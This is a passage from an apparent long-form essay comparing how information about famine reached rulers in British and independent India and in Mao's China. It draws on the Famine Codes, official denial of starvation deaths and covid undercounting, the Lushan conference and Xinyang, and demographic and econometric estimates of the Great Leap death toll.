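Maharashtra's relief works followed a principle much older than Indian democracy. British India had frequent famines in the nineteenth century, and its officials usually noticed them when starving people began to crowd into the towns. In 1880 a Famine Commission proposed written instructions for every province, which became the Famine Codes. The codes listed warning signs for local officials to watch for, such as crop failures, rising prices and unusual migration, and required them to declare a famine when enough signs appeared. Officials then had to open public works near people's homes, at a cash wage just high enough to live on, and give free relief to those who could not work. People who were not in need were unlikely to take such work at that wage, so officials did not have to decide who was poor enough to qualify.

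The Codes worked fairly well until 1896. They failed in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, when harvests collapsed over most of the country, relief wages were too low and the government refused to stop grain exports. After that India had few famines until 1943, even though food output per head fell by about a third between the 1890s and the 1940s, according to official statistics. *The Demography of Indian Famines* (Maharatna 1992) also dates the decline in famines from the 1870s, and attributes it mainly to more generous and effective relief and partly to better transport and a more varied economy.

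This weakens Sen's claim in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that famines "disappeared suddenly" when India became a democracy. They had largely disappeared forty years earlier. In the four decades before independence, India had one enormous famine, during the Second World War, so the contrast between British and independent India rests largely on that one event. India also had railways before it had democracy, and they let merchants move grain across the country within days.

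But a government had to choose to apply the Codes. The governor of Bengal had one and did not use it, and voters could not remove him for that. Drèze, who admires the Codes more than most, thinks that after 1947 a real but weak commitment to preventing famine became a "political compulsion", and that independent governments also dropped the British refusal to interfere in the grain trade. Most plausibly, the Codes supplied the method and democracy made it harder for a government not to use it. Bihar had both a Code and an election, and its government still acted late, so this claim should not be put too strongly.

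Another weakness of the Codes was that they were designed for drought. Drèze suspects that this is why relief failed in the north-eastern state of Assam in 1974–75, when the crisis had a different cause.

Case histories can't settle how much each of these causes contributed. Ravallion's *Famines and Economics* (1996) lists poverty, poor infrastructure, an unprepared government and a relatively closed political regime as sources of vulnerability, and independent India differed from Bengal in 1943 on several of these at once. It also had peace for most of the period and, in the 1960s, a foreign donor with surplus grain. We can't compare Maharashtra with an otherwise similar state that had the Famine Code but no elections. Historians have also mostly studied notorious crises, which tells us little about how often a district suffered unnoticed and received no help.

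Cases are much better at showing who did what and when. They establish that the government in Bengal knew about the famine and chose not to act, that an election helped to delay the declaration of famine in Bihar, and that legislators and labourers pressed for work in Maharashtra. A case can also refute the claim that a free press and elections always prevent famine, if the deaths are numerous and well documented. Bihar comes closest to doing so, but its death statistics are too poor.

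### Deaths that officials deny

Elections and newspapers give officials a strong reason to prevent starvation, but also a reason to call it something else. Officials were already doing this before independence. An inquiry into a famine at Puri, on the east coast, in 1919 described how village watchmen received orders to record starvation deaths as sickness. In 1966–67 the authorities listed 2,353 alleged starvation deaths across India and at one point admitted 217, then said these people had committed suicide by "voluntary starvation". Yet doctors in Bihar had seen five of their 49 patients with famine oedema, the swelling that comes with extreme hunger, die in hospital.

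In *Freedom from famine* (1997), the political scientist Dan Banik asked whether Indian governments heed early warnings from the press and the opposition. His later book, *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007), examines Kalahandi, a poor district in the eastern state of Orissa. Newspapers reported starvation there year after year and politicians made speeches about it, but officials attributed the deaths to disease and people continued to die. The two sides argued over the cause of each death, which is very hard to prove when someone who has been underfed for years catches a fever and dies.

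Reporting from nearby Bolangir shows how easily officials could avoid knowing how many people were leaving. India Environment Portal's *Death by starvation* quotes an estimate that more than 60,000 people had left the district since September 1992. The administration had compiled no figures of its own, although mass migration was one of the signs that the Famine Codes had required officials to look for.

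Such disputes continue. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in the eastern state of Jharkhand after her family lost its ration card because the card was not linked to the national identity database. Her mother said the girl had died asking for rice, while the state government attributed the death to malaria. The fifth step of the chain worked, but only after her death, when the national press took up the case.

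These deaths are few compared with those in a famine, and they do not contradict Sen, who always said that Indian democracy tolerates chronic hunger. But they show that publicity can lead to denial as well as relief. The covid-19 pandemic raised the same problem on a far larger scale.

India had officially counted about 481,000 covid deaths by the end of 2021. In May 2022 the World Health Organization estimated that the country had had 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, almost ten times as many. The Indian government rejected the estimate, objecting in particular to the use of a mathematical model when India had its own registration data. The government published those data in 2025. They show 10.2 million registered deaths in 2021, about 2.1 million more than in 2020, while the official covid toll for 2021 was roughly 330,000. Some of the increase may reflect better registration,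 and some people died of other things because hospitals were full. Even so, the official covid count is not credible given the government's own registration figures.

Indian journalists found evidence in 2021 that official figures missed many covid deaths. That May, the Gujarati newspaper Divya Bhaskar added up the death certificates issued in the state of Gujarat over 71 days and got nearly 124,000, compared with about 58,000 in the same period of 2020. The state had reported 4,218 covid deaths. In July the national government told parliament that no state had specifically reported a death from lack of oxygen, although newspapers had covered many such deaths that spring.

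In early March 2021, before the wave, a scientific panel set up by the government also warned officials about a new and more contagious variant, Reuters reported. The governing party kept holding mass election rallies into April. It lost the state election in West Bengal in May, but in 2022 it won again in Uttar Pradesh, where bodies had washed up on the banks of the Ganges. A pandemic is harder to stop than a famine, and other governments undercounted too. But this was a sudden and very visible disaster, the kind Sen expected democracies to handle well, and voters punished the governing party unevenly at best.

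### The Indian press today

Sen's claim was always about countries with a relatively free press, and India's press has become less free. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, ranked India 80th of 139 countries in its first index in 2002 and 151st of 180 in 2025. The exact positions mean little because the ranking method has changed and depends partly on questionnaires, but there is no serious dispute that press freedom in India has declined.

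Three cases show how the pressure works. In 2019 Pawan Jaiswal, a local reporter in Uttar Pradesh, filmed schoolchildren eating flatbread and salt for their free midday meal. The police opened a criminal conspiracy case against him and dropped it some months later. In July 2021, two months after the count of death certificates in Gujarat, tax inspectors searched the offices of Divya Bhaskar's parent company. The government said it was investigating tax evasion, and the company said it was being punished for its reporting. At the end of 2022 Gautam Adani, a billionaire widely seen as close to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, took control of NDTV, one of the few television channels that had regularly criticised the government.

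Still, Jaiswal's film reached the whole country and the death certificates made the front page. India has thousands of newspapers in many languages, and a government would find it very difficult to hide a famine on the scale of Bengal's from all of them. It might be able to hide a smaller disaster. Early warnings depend on reporters in remote districts, who are usually badly paid and have no lawyer, and who now take a larger risk when they write that people there are starving.

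Elections remain competitive. In 2024 Modi's party lost its majority in parliament and needed allies to stay in office. Yet V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that grades political systems, has classed India as an "electoral autocracy" since its 2021 report, largely because of pressure on the media and civil society. If India had a large famine now, Sen's defenders could cite V-Dem to argue that the country was no longer a functioning democracy.

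## What archives and memoirs show about the Chinese famine

Two years before the Great Leap Forward, China's leaders made a smaller version of the same mistakes and corrected them. In late 1955 Mao began to push for faster collectivisation and much bigger harvests. *Mao's Great Famine*, by the historian Frank Dikötter, reports that some provinces had famine by the spring of 1956. Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, a senior economic planner, called for an end to "rash advance", and the party stopped the drive before the end of the year. Mao resented this, and wrote "I will not read this" across the top of a newspaper editorial that criticised the haste. The warning still got through the first four steps of the chain within months, although China had no free press and no elections that could remove its rulers.

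### From the Anti-Rightist Campaign to the search for hidden grain

By 1958 nobody in the leadership was willing to stop Mao a second time. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, which Deng Xiaoping directed, the party sent many of its critics to do hard labour in remote areas. Over the following winter Mao attacked Zhou and other cautious leaders at a series of party conferences. He also got the party to replace the term "rash advance" with "leap forward", and few leaders dared to object in the middle of a purge. A further campaign, which lasted until the summer of 1958, targeted party members who had criticised economic policy, and several provincial leaders lost their posts to Mao's close followers. Officials could still see what was happening in the fields, but reporting it, the second step of the chain, had become much more dangerous.

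Some bad news still reached Beijing. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, describes an early warning found in a collection of party documents. On 25 April 1958 the Central Committee's General Office distributed a summary of telephone reports of severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui 1.3 million people had no food supplies, in Shandong 150,000 had fled their villages, and in Gansu 795 had died. The officials who compiled the summary blamed local cadres for failing to find the shortages and sell grain back to the villages in time. Bernstein thinks the obvious cause was the previous winter's procurement drive, when officials took too much grain because they were afraid of being called rightists. This warning failed at the fourth step, because the centre accepted that people were hungry but did not change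 the policy that had caused the hunger.

That summer officials began to compete over harvests. Chayashan, a model commune in Henan, had about 3,000 visitors a day for three months, most of them cadres who had come to learn its methods. Back home, they had to promise equally impressive harvests. In December 1958 the party announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, about twice the previous year's. In August 1959 it cut the figure to 250 million, which was still far too high.

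| Grain, million tonnes | 1958 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the year, as of December 1958 | – | 525 |
| Harvest first claimed | 375 | 270 |
| Harvest in later official statistics | 200 | 170 |

The real harvest of 1958 left little to spare. Ó Gráda (2011) estimates in *Great Leap into Famine* that it provided about 2,170 calories per person per day, or less if the figure of 200 million tonnes is still exaggerated. But leaders thought they had nearly twice as much food and saw no reason to keep everyone in the fields. By Mao's count, 90 million people took part in the campaign to make steel.

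The false figures became dangerous when the state used them to decide how much grain to collect. A commune that grew 1,000 tonnes, reported 2,000 and had to hand over a quarter of the reported crop would lose 500 tonnes, half of what it grew. According to figures that Bernstein cites, the state took 39.7 per cent of the national grain crop in the 1959–60 season. After selling some back to rural areas, it kept a record 28 per cent. On a harvest of 170 million tonnes, those shares are about 67 million and 48 million tonnes.

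China exported about 4.2 million tonnes of grain in 1959, enough to feed nearly 17 million people for a year at 250 kilograms of unmilled grain each. But exports were less than a tenth of the grain the state kept. Most of the rest fed the cities, and some went into reserves, so ending exports would have saved many lives but not ended the famine.

When communes could not deliver the grain they had reported, officials concluded that peasants were hiding it. Some were, which made the suspicion hard to disprove. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, county leaders tortured party secretaries, brigade leaders and accountants to make them find the missing grain, and these men then went home and tortured villagers. One commune secretary warned his cadres that he would treat anyone who refused to join in the beatings as a rightist. Officials who suspected hoarding took an empty granary as a sign of theft, and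 a village looked more disloyal to them as its hunger became more obvious. The third step of the chain, belief, therefore failed too.

Villagers also tried to bypass local officials by writing to higher authorities. Bernstein counts six cases in the collection in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao, the Central Committee or a provincial committee. A county secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters. In one of them, a cadre in the propaganda department wrote to Mao about the false harvest figures and the mass starvation. The party publicly humiliated the cadre and sent him to do hard labour. In Shizhu, some people walked to other counties to post their letters. Investigators later found that what ordinary people in Shizhu had written was "fairly accurate".

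The economists Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) note in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the government also barred peasants from migrating. Many still fled, but far fewer starving people reached the cities than otherwise would have. In Bengal in 1943, the dying had walked into Calcutta, where an editor could photograph them. In China the fifth step was blocked both because there was no independent editor to do that and because officials kept most of the dying out of sight.

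### The Lushan conference

Mao already knew a good deal about the famine by the summer of 1959. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) reports that in the late autumn of 1958 he had condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had caused epidemics, starvation and deaths. He recognised that a major cause was the pressure on officials to avoid looking like rightists. He had heard that 40,000 people had starved in Yunnan, and in the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk. For a time he sounded like his critics, and *Frank Dikötter, Mao's Great Famine*, a review by the historian Lucien Bianco (2011), quotes him as saying, "I stand on the side of right deviation."

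When party leaders met in July at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province, many therefore expected the retreat to continue. One participant recalled in Time's *No Dissent* that the mood was upbeat at the start, and had expected the Central Committee to amend the radical policies.

According to Alexander's *The Great Famine*, Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, who had commanded China's forces in the Korean War, had travelled in Hunan and concluded that its production figures were inflated. Chen Yun had gone to Henan and decided that false reports from the communes had misled the provincial leaders. On 14 July Peng wrote Mao a private letter. He began with the achievements of 1958, then said that exaggerated harvest reports had convinced people that the food problem was solved, that the small steel furnaces had brought both losses and gains, and that "petit-bourgeois fanaticism" had led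 the party into left-wing mistakes. He didn't say that people were dying in large numbers. Ó Gráda notes that Peng's protests were less about the famine than about the follies of the Leap's first phase.

Mao circulated the letter among the leaders and replied on 23 July. In Mao (1959), *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, he conceded much of the criticism. He said the steel campaign had caused chaos "on a grand scale" and that he bore the main responsibility. But he dismissed the shortages as "too few vegetables, too few hair-grips, no soap", and said they had lasted only a few months. He also complained that his critics had deliberately mentioned the losses before the gains, and said he had learned to "listen for one or two weeks and then counter-attack".

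Mao also said that newspapers should not print such things, because if they reported one mistake by each of China's 700,000 or so production brigades (the units below the commune), the people would rise up and overthrow the government. Mao and Sen both thought that bad news in the papers endangers a government, but Mao saw this as a reason to keep it out. He said that if the government deserved to fall, he would lead the peasants against it himself, and would raise another army if the present one refused to follow him. His chief critic was the defence minister, so the other leaders probably heard this as a demand to choose between the two men.

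They chose Mao, and in August the Central Committee condemned Peng and several others, including Zhang Wentian, a former head of the party, as an "anti-party clique". Mao had already told Zhang, in a letter in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, that his old "malaria" had come back. Peng lost his ministry and his role in the leadership but nominally remained on the Central Committee. Red Guards later persecuted him, and he died in 1974.

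The party then hunted for people who agreed with Peng. It branded 3.65 million cadres as rightists in 1959–60, about 70 per cent of them wrongly, as it admitted in May 1961. Officials in starving counties could see that Peng had been ruined for writing privately to the chairman, even though he was a member of the Politburo and the rules allowed it. The cadres who beat villagers for grain that winter had good reason to think that they would be punished too if they refused.

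Even after the famine, Liu Shaoqi, who had succeeded Mao as head of state, defended the purge of Peng at a party conference on 27 January 1962. Schoenhals and Stone (1990) translated the passage in *More Edited Records*; the party had left it out of its official edition of Liu's works. Liu said that quite a few things in Peng's letter were factually correct and that Peng had made no error by writing to the chairman, but that he had led a secret faction and had foreign connections. Liu said other people who had said similar things had a right to do so, because they had not plotted. By this reasoning, an official who reported the truth was safe only as long as the leaders thought him loyal. Schoenhals and Stone consider the charges against Peng either doubtful or unproven.

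Dikötter argues that if the leaders had changed course at Lushan, the famine would have killed millions of people rather than tens of millions. This is plausible because the state did not collect grain until around November, and deaths did not peak until the following spring, when villages had used up the grain the state left them. By July, the warning had reached Mao, and he accepted much of it. It failed at the fourth step because he refused to act on it, and the purge then stopped many officials below him from reporting at all.

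### Xinyang

Xinyang prefecture, in southern Henan, included Chayashan, the commune so many cadres had visited. Mao said he felt as though he had found a treasure when he first read Chayashan's regulations. Henan's leader, Wu Zhipu, had been among the first to set up communes, and in March 1959 Mao had told every province to adopt Henan's method of collecting grain. Officials in Xinyang therefore had more to lose than most by admitting failure.

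The fullest account of what followed is *Tombstone* (2008), by Yang Jisheng, a Xinhua journalist who used his position to enter provincial archives and collected documents on the famine for about a decade. According to Yang, drought cut Xinyang's harvest by almost half in 1959. Zhang Shufan, the head of the prefecture's administration, gave a realistic estimate of the crop, but the party committee preferred a much higher one and based its grain collection on that. After Lushan, the committee attacked Zhang as a right deviationist, and he later described this in a memoir. Militiamen guarded the roads to stop people leaving, and the postal service held back more than 12,000 letters.

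Bernstein puts deaths from hunger and violence there between October 1959 and April 1960 at 1.05 million, about 14 per cent of the population. Zhang had seen the danger and reported it, so the first two steps worked inside the prefecture. His superiors refused to believe him and then kept the information from getting out.

### What finally got through

Li Fuchun, the head of the planning commission, handed Mao a report on Xinyang in late October 1960, about six months after the worst of the deaths. Mao was visibly shaken, and he blamed class enemies among the lower officials rather than his own policy. But in November the leadership issued an emergency directive that let villagers keep private plots, reopen local markets and rest for eight hours a day. Over the winter it sent investigators into the countryside, and China began to buy large quantities of grain from the West.

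Mao (1961), *Speech At The Ninth Plenum Of The Eighth CPC Central Committee*, called on the party to return to "investigation and study". Liu Shaoqi took this seriously and went to his home village in Hunan that spring, where he refused to rely on what the local authorities told him. Villagers said there had been no drought the year before and that people had caused the disaster. Liu came back saying the centre was mainly to blame. Hu Yaobang, then head of the Communist Youth League, spent 25 days in Hunan and Anhui that autumn and said nobody could believe how awful it was without seeing it. Senior leaders learned the truth by going to see for themselves, and they could have done so two years earlier.

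In January 1962 more than 7,000 officials met in Beijing to discuss what had gone wrong. On the 30th, Mao told them, "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below" (Mao 1962, *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference*). In June 1961 he had criticised his own mistakes at a party conference and asked the officials there to pass this on to their provinces. Many districts never heard about it, because officials who had kept bad news from Mao for years also withheld his self-criticism.

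Mao used "democracy" to mean that officials should be allowed to speak before the party made its decision and everyone obeyed, not that anyone could vote him out. He told officials not to fear criticism, since the worst that could happen to them was demotion or transfer, which he thought was good for people. Three days earlier, he had interrupted Liu's speech to call Peng the real leader of an old conspiracy. Peng had criticised Mao, so everyone in the hall could see that doing so was still dangerous.

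The conference did not produce an honest public account either. Dikötter reports that Liu told the conference that the famine was a man-made disaster. But the historian Anthony Garnaut says in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014) that the prevailing view was that natural disasters were the main cause of serious agricultural problems and some deaths from malnutrition in isolated districts. That summer Liu told Mao that history would judge them both. Liu died in custody in 1969, during the Cultural Revolution.

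### Was Mao misled?

In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter (2010) says that Mao "knew about the horror" and demanded still more grain. Dikötter's best-known evidence comes from a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959. According to the minutes, Mao said it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. If Mao meant this literally, he accepted mass death before the worst of the famine began.

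Bernstein reads the remark as hyperbole and compares it with Mao's casual talk about losing half of humanity in a nuclear war. Garnaut and Philip Short, a biographer of Mao, think the "people" were industrial projects. They point out that at the same meeting Mao wanted to cut the number of major projects from 1,078 to 500, a little under half. On their reading, he meant that half the projects had to die so that the others could get enough steel and money. Dikötter replied that this would be a very strange metaphor in the middle of mass starvation. It would be, but Mao often used strange metaphors, and Garnaut and Short's reading is more convincing.

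The remark may have done harm whatever Mao meant by it. Soon afterwards someone put up a poster in Shandong saying that Mao had given orders to let half the population starve. Bernstein suspects that such language encouraged officials to take grain from people who would die without it.

Mao's other comments at the meeting are harder to excuse. He said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain. Dikötter treats this as an order to take a third, though it reads more like an upper limit. Mao didn't say whether he meant the amount before or after resale. The next season, the state exceeded the limit before resale but not after. Either way, he based the limit on the risk of revolt, not on how much villagers needed to eat.

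Ó Gráda thinks the leaders were late to grasp the scale of the famine. Mao's doctor, whom Dikötter treats as a reliable witness on other matters, doubted that Mao really knew what was happening. China had no secret police as well informed as the Soviet Union's, and even the China experts at the British embassy had no idea. Ó Gráda still blames Mao, but for "culpable ignorance" rather than for deliberately starving people.

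The dates of Mao's decisions are better evidence than the remark about half the people. When he heard about deaths in late 1958, he restrained some of the worst practices. At Lushan in August 1959, he revived the same policies, refusing to act on what he knew they had done the first time. In the spring of 1960 he again expressed concern about abnormal deaths but did not apply enough pressure to stop them. He received the Xinyang report that October, and the emergency directive followed within weeks. Such a quick change suggests he had not known how bad things were, but it came fifteen months after Lushan.

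Bernstein's 2006 article fits this sequence best. He argues that Mao wilfully ignored what he had learned in 1958 because he wanted extreme results. Mao probably didn't know the full scale of the famine in 1960, but largely because he had punished people for telling him about it in 1959. Better statistics alone would not have saved the villages, since Mao already knew enough at Lushan to stop.

Yang puts more of the blame on the political system, in which each official obeyed the people above him and tyrannised the people below. This helps explain why so many officials behaved like Mao without direct orders from him, but not why some provinces suffered so much more than others. In 1960 the official death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui and 12.3 in Shaanxi, though both provinces were under Mao and the same political system. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province,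 1958–1962*, compared counties in one of the worst-hit provinces. He agrees that the centre's zeal contributed significantly to the death toll, but rejects the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the party leadership.

Dikötter argues that Mao would never have prevailed if Liu and Zhou had acted against him, and they had the example of 1956 to follow. But whoever moved first would not have known who would join him, and Peng Dehuai's fate showed what could happen to him. In *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?*, Torigian (2026) draws a similar lesson from the biography of Peng Zhen, another senior official who had once been Mao's enforcer, and calls it folly to hope that party officials will break ranks.

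### What the files leave out

Historians know this much because local party committees kept detailed records and, for a few years, let some outsiders read them. Dikötter worked in dozens of archives between 2005 and 2009. He found minutes of top-level meetings in provincial collections, because the central leadership had to keep provincial leaders informed. Such papers can show what a report contained, when someone sent it and sometimes who received it, but they rarely show whether the recipient read or believed it. The best evidence of what Mao read and believed is probably in the Central Party Archives in Beijing, which remain closed.

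The files that historians have seen are also a lopsided sample. The historian Zhou Xun gathered about a thousand documents and published 121 of them in the collection that Bernstein reviewed. Fifty-six of these concern Sichuan and only three come from Henan. About two thirds date from 1961 and 1962, after Mao had ordered officials to find out what had happened. He had already decided to blame the lower ranks, and the investigators wrote a great deal about violent village cadres and little about the provincial leaders who had driven them on. The collection contains few reports that officials sent upwards at the height of the terror. It is hard to tell how much this is due to officials' silence and how much to what Zhou found or selected.

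Dikötter's research did not cover the archives of Anhui and Henan, two of the worst-hit provinces. Ó Gráda also complains that Dikötter often gives large numbers without discussing their reliability, including a figure of 67,000 people clubbed to death in Xinyang. Memoirs fill some of the gaps, but the memoirists wrote decades later, when they knew how the famine had ended. Zhang Shufan had a reputation to restore, and Mao's doctor, who wrote his memoir in America, had come to despise Mao.

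From about 2012, after Dikötter had done his research, many Chinese archives withdrew files they had previously opened. In 2013 party journals began to publish articles by Sun Jingxian, a mathematician who called the figure of 30 million deaths a "massive rumour" and put the toll below 2.5 million. He argued that most of the missing people had only moved and dropped out of the registers. Garnaut, who heard the debate at a conference in Wuhan in 2014, thought the argument's weaknesses were obvious. Sun had ignored the censuses and fertility surveys that demographers rely on. But Chinese readers who searched online now found two competing views of the famine, and the government still banned *Tombstone*.

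Yang was able to reply to Sun at length in *Annals of the Yellow Emperor*, a liberal history magazine in Beijing that he helped to edit. In 2016 the authorities took control of the magazine and replaced its leadership. Earlier that year Xinhua, Yang's former employer, had forbidden him to travel to Harvard to collect a prize for his book.

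## What population data and econometrics show about the Chinese famine

For twenty years nobody outside the Chinese government could count the famine's dead, because China published almost no population figures. In 1982 it held a census and also surveyed about 300,000 women, roughly one in a thousand, asking each to list the children she had borne. A year later the National Bureau of Statistics released its birth and death rates for the famine years. Serious demographic research began only with the census, according to *The Great Leap Forward and the Famine*, an overview of the literature.

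### How many people died

Demographers could now find deaths that registrars had missed. Where few people move in or out,

deaths between two censuses = births between them − growth in population

Suppose a county had 400,000 people at one census and 460,000 at the next, and women's answers to the fertility survey implied 190,000 births in between. Then 130,000 people must have died. If the registrars recorded only 100,000 deaths, they missed nearly a quarter. Judith Banister, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, used the censuses and the survey to correct the national death rates. She estimated about 18 deaths per thousand people in 1957 and about 45 in 1960, compared with official figures of 10.8 and 25.4.

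A researcher still has to decide in which years the unregistered deaths happened and how many of the dead would have died without the famine. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimated toll by 650,000 deaths a year, or about 2 million over the three famine years.

The lowest estimates in wide use rest on official figures. Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton, published a total of 16.5 million in 1981, before the census. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) gets almost the same total from the data released in 1983: 4.1 million excess deaths in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. The historian Cao Shuji instead added up the losses area by area from local gazetteers, the official histories that Chinese counties publish. Dikötter raised Cao's total by more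 than a third because party investigators had often recorded more deaths than the gazetteers did. The Cato Institute's *There’s a mystery in China that’s decades old* calculates that China would have had about 52 million more people by 1962 if its population had kept growing as it had up to 1958. That figure includes many babies who were never conceived.

| Estimate | Excess deaths | What counts as normal |
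|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 16 million | Official death rates of 1955–57, about 11.5 per thousand |
| Banister | 30 million | Corrected death rates, about 18 per thousand in 1957 |
| Cao | 32.5 million | Each area's own population record |
| Cato Institute | 36 million | Average birth and death rates of the period |
| Dikötter | At least 45 million | 10 per thousand |

The official death rates are too low, so any total that uses them uncorrected is probably too low as well. Dikötter's figure is too high. Ó Gráda objects that its normal death rate of 10 per thousand is implausible for so poor a country, and that if the Communists had cut the rate that far by 1958, they had already saved more than 30 million lives. Raising the normal rate from 10 to 15 per thousand would remove about 13 million excess deaths over four years. A toll of around 30 million has the best support, because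 Banister and Cao came close to it using different sources. The choice of estimate matters less for the comparison with India, since even Coale's figure is more than five times Sen's estimate for Bengal.

Sun (2016), in *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship" (1959-1961)*, rejects all of these totals and again blames migration and the way officials recorded it. The registers were certainly poor, but mistakes in recording migrants would not lead mothers to report child deaths in a survey. Zhao and Reimondos used survey answers from individuals and found that child mortality rose sharply while marriages and births fell, with rural and less educated families suffering most.

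### More grain, more deaths

The famine was much worse in some places than in others. In the worst-hit counties, one person in five died in 1960, according to records collected by Kasahara and Li for *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2017). Anhui's official death rate that year was nearly four times that of neighboring Jiangsu.

To explain this unevenness, Meng and colleagues gathered yearly figures on deaths, harvests and procurement for 19 provinces, which held 77 per cent of China's people. Sichuan, one of the worst-hit provinces, is missing because it has no death figures for 1958 and 1959.

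They first checked whether the countryside as a whole had run out of food. After procurement, the 1959 harvest left rural people an average of 237 kilograms of grain each, or 2,329 calories a day. They estimated that the average villager, counting children and the old, needed 1,871 calories for heavy labour and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. The survival figure is partly a guess, and the 2,329 calories include grain lost to seed, animal feed and waste. But if these took a fifth of the grain, villagers would still have had about 1,860 calories each, enough to prevent mass starvation if the food had been shared evenly. Food was divided unequally both between places and within villages, where cadres controlled the communal kitchens. No statistics record the inequality within villages.

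In the famine years, a province that grew twice as much grain per head as another had about 10 per cent more deaths the following year. In ordinary years there was no clear link. The effect is modest, but a simple crop failure could not produce it, since one would then expect the most deaths where people grew the least grain.

Local officials had falsified the harvest figures, so the three economists did not rely on them. They used each province's weather, soil, land and rural population to estimate what it should have grown, based on the pattern in the years before and after the Leap. They repeated the test on 511 counties, measuring the famine by how many people born in each year were still alive at the 1990 census. Counties with better natural conditions for grain had fewer survivors born in the famine years, even compared with others in the same province.

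### Quotas fixed before the harvest

Meng and colleagues trace this pattern to the way the state set its quotas. Early in the year, planners set each region's quota at the amount they expected it to grow beyond its own needs, based on past harvests that were often two years old. In the autumn, officials collected the full quota even if the harvest had been poor.

Take two regions with equal populations, and suppose the state means to leave every villager 170 kilograms of grain. The numbers are invented.

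| Kilograms of grain per head | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 200 |
| Quota (everything above 170) | 130 | 30 |
| Actual harvest, 20 per cent lower | 240 | 160 |
| Left for the villagers | 110 | 130 |

Region A still has the larger harvest, but its people are hungrier. Losing a fifth of a large harvest means losing more grain than losing a fifth of a small one, and under a fixed quota the villagers bear the whole loss.

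Now suppose the planners learn the true harvests before they collect. If they kept to their rule of taking only what exceeds 170 kilograms, they would take 70 from A and nothing from B, leaving villagers with 170 and 160. But for each pair of villagers, one from A and one from B, the state would get 70 kilograms instead of the planned 160, and the cities would get less. If the planners insisted on the full 160, the fairest division would leave 120 in each region. The only effect of better information would then be to move 10 kilograms a head from B to A.

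To estimate how many people the rule killed, Meng and colleagues calculated the gap between the harvest planners would have expected in each province and the province's probable harvest. Between 1954 and 1964, large shortfalls were associated with higher death rates. Where there was no shortfall, their model predicts a death rate of about 10.3 per thousand, close to the official rate just before the famine. They attribute 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths to the rule, depending on which other factors they allow for, such as the zeal of provincial leaders. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it cannot separate deaths caused by taking too much grain from deaths caused by sending it back too late.

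The quotas were rigid partly because administration was weak. Most of the countryside had no telephone lines, and the purge of 1957 had removed many of the statisticians. But planners also had a reason to want fixed quotas, because if reporting a bad harvest lowered a village's quota, every village would have a reason to report one. A fixed quota removes that incentive, but it also makes no allowance for villages that truthfully report a bad harvest.

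### Rigid quotas or false reports?

Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was so rigid. After the Yangtze flooded in 1954, the state cut procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in 450,000 tonnes from elsewhere. It also helped flooded provinces in 1956. Fan and colleagues think the state stopped adjusting quotas to harvests in 1959 because Beijing no longer knew how large the harvests were. All 22 provinces in their data had exaggerated the 1958 harvest, by amounts ranging from 13 per cent in Jilin to 308 per cent in Shandong.

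They could not observe what officials knew about the famine, so they inferred it from how officials distributed grain. The central government decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remainder to sell back to hungry villages. If officials at both levels knew about the famine, both should have favoured the places that were suffering.

In 1954, Beijing took about 28 tonnes less grain from a province for every 100 tonnes its harvest fell short. In 1959 it took no less from the provinces with the worst shortfalls, and perhaps slightly more. It did not ease its demands on them again until 1961, when it took about 12 tonnes less for every 100 tonnes lost. Provincial officials had already reacted in 1959, selling about 15 extra tonnes back to the villages for every 100 tonnes lost, apparently often without telling Beijing. Fan and colleagues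 conclude that the provinces knew about the famine while the central government did not.

Other evidence suggests that the leaders really believed there was a surplus. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that, even after allowing for exaggeration, the harvest was at least the 375 million tonnes the party later announced. Mao suggested resting some of the land, and the area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959, a cut that a government expecting a shortage would have been very unlikely to make.

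The inference from grain transfers has a serious weakness, however. Fan and colleagues assume that Beijing would have helped if it had known, because letting peasants starve would have been political suicide for a party that depended on them. But the grain would have moved in the same way if the leaders had known and refused to help, so we can't tell from the figures which happened. The archives show that Mao had heard enough by the Lushan conference to change course. Fan and colleagues themselves mention a few reports of shortages that reached Beijing in 1959. The central government told the provinces to find their own solutions, and some months later the provinces replied that the problem was under control. The study is more convincing about the provincial leaders, who knew that people were starving, gave some grain back and kept quiet.

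Kasahara and Li's findings fall between the two sides. They assembled yearly records of deaths, harvests and procurement for individual counties. County data matter because most of the variation in the famine was within provinces. Following each county over time also let them control for lasting differences between places, which Meng and colleagues did not do in their main provincial tests. They found that quotas responded much less to the current harvest during the Leap than in ordinary years. They estimate that 27 per cent fewer people would have died in 1960 if the state had set quotas in 1959 as it did in 1957. This is slightly below the range that Meng and colleagues give, but it covers only the effect of the change in the rule since 1957.

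### Exports, factories and cities

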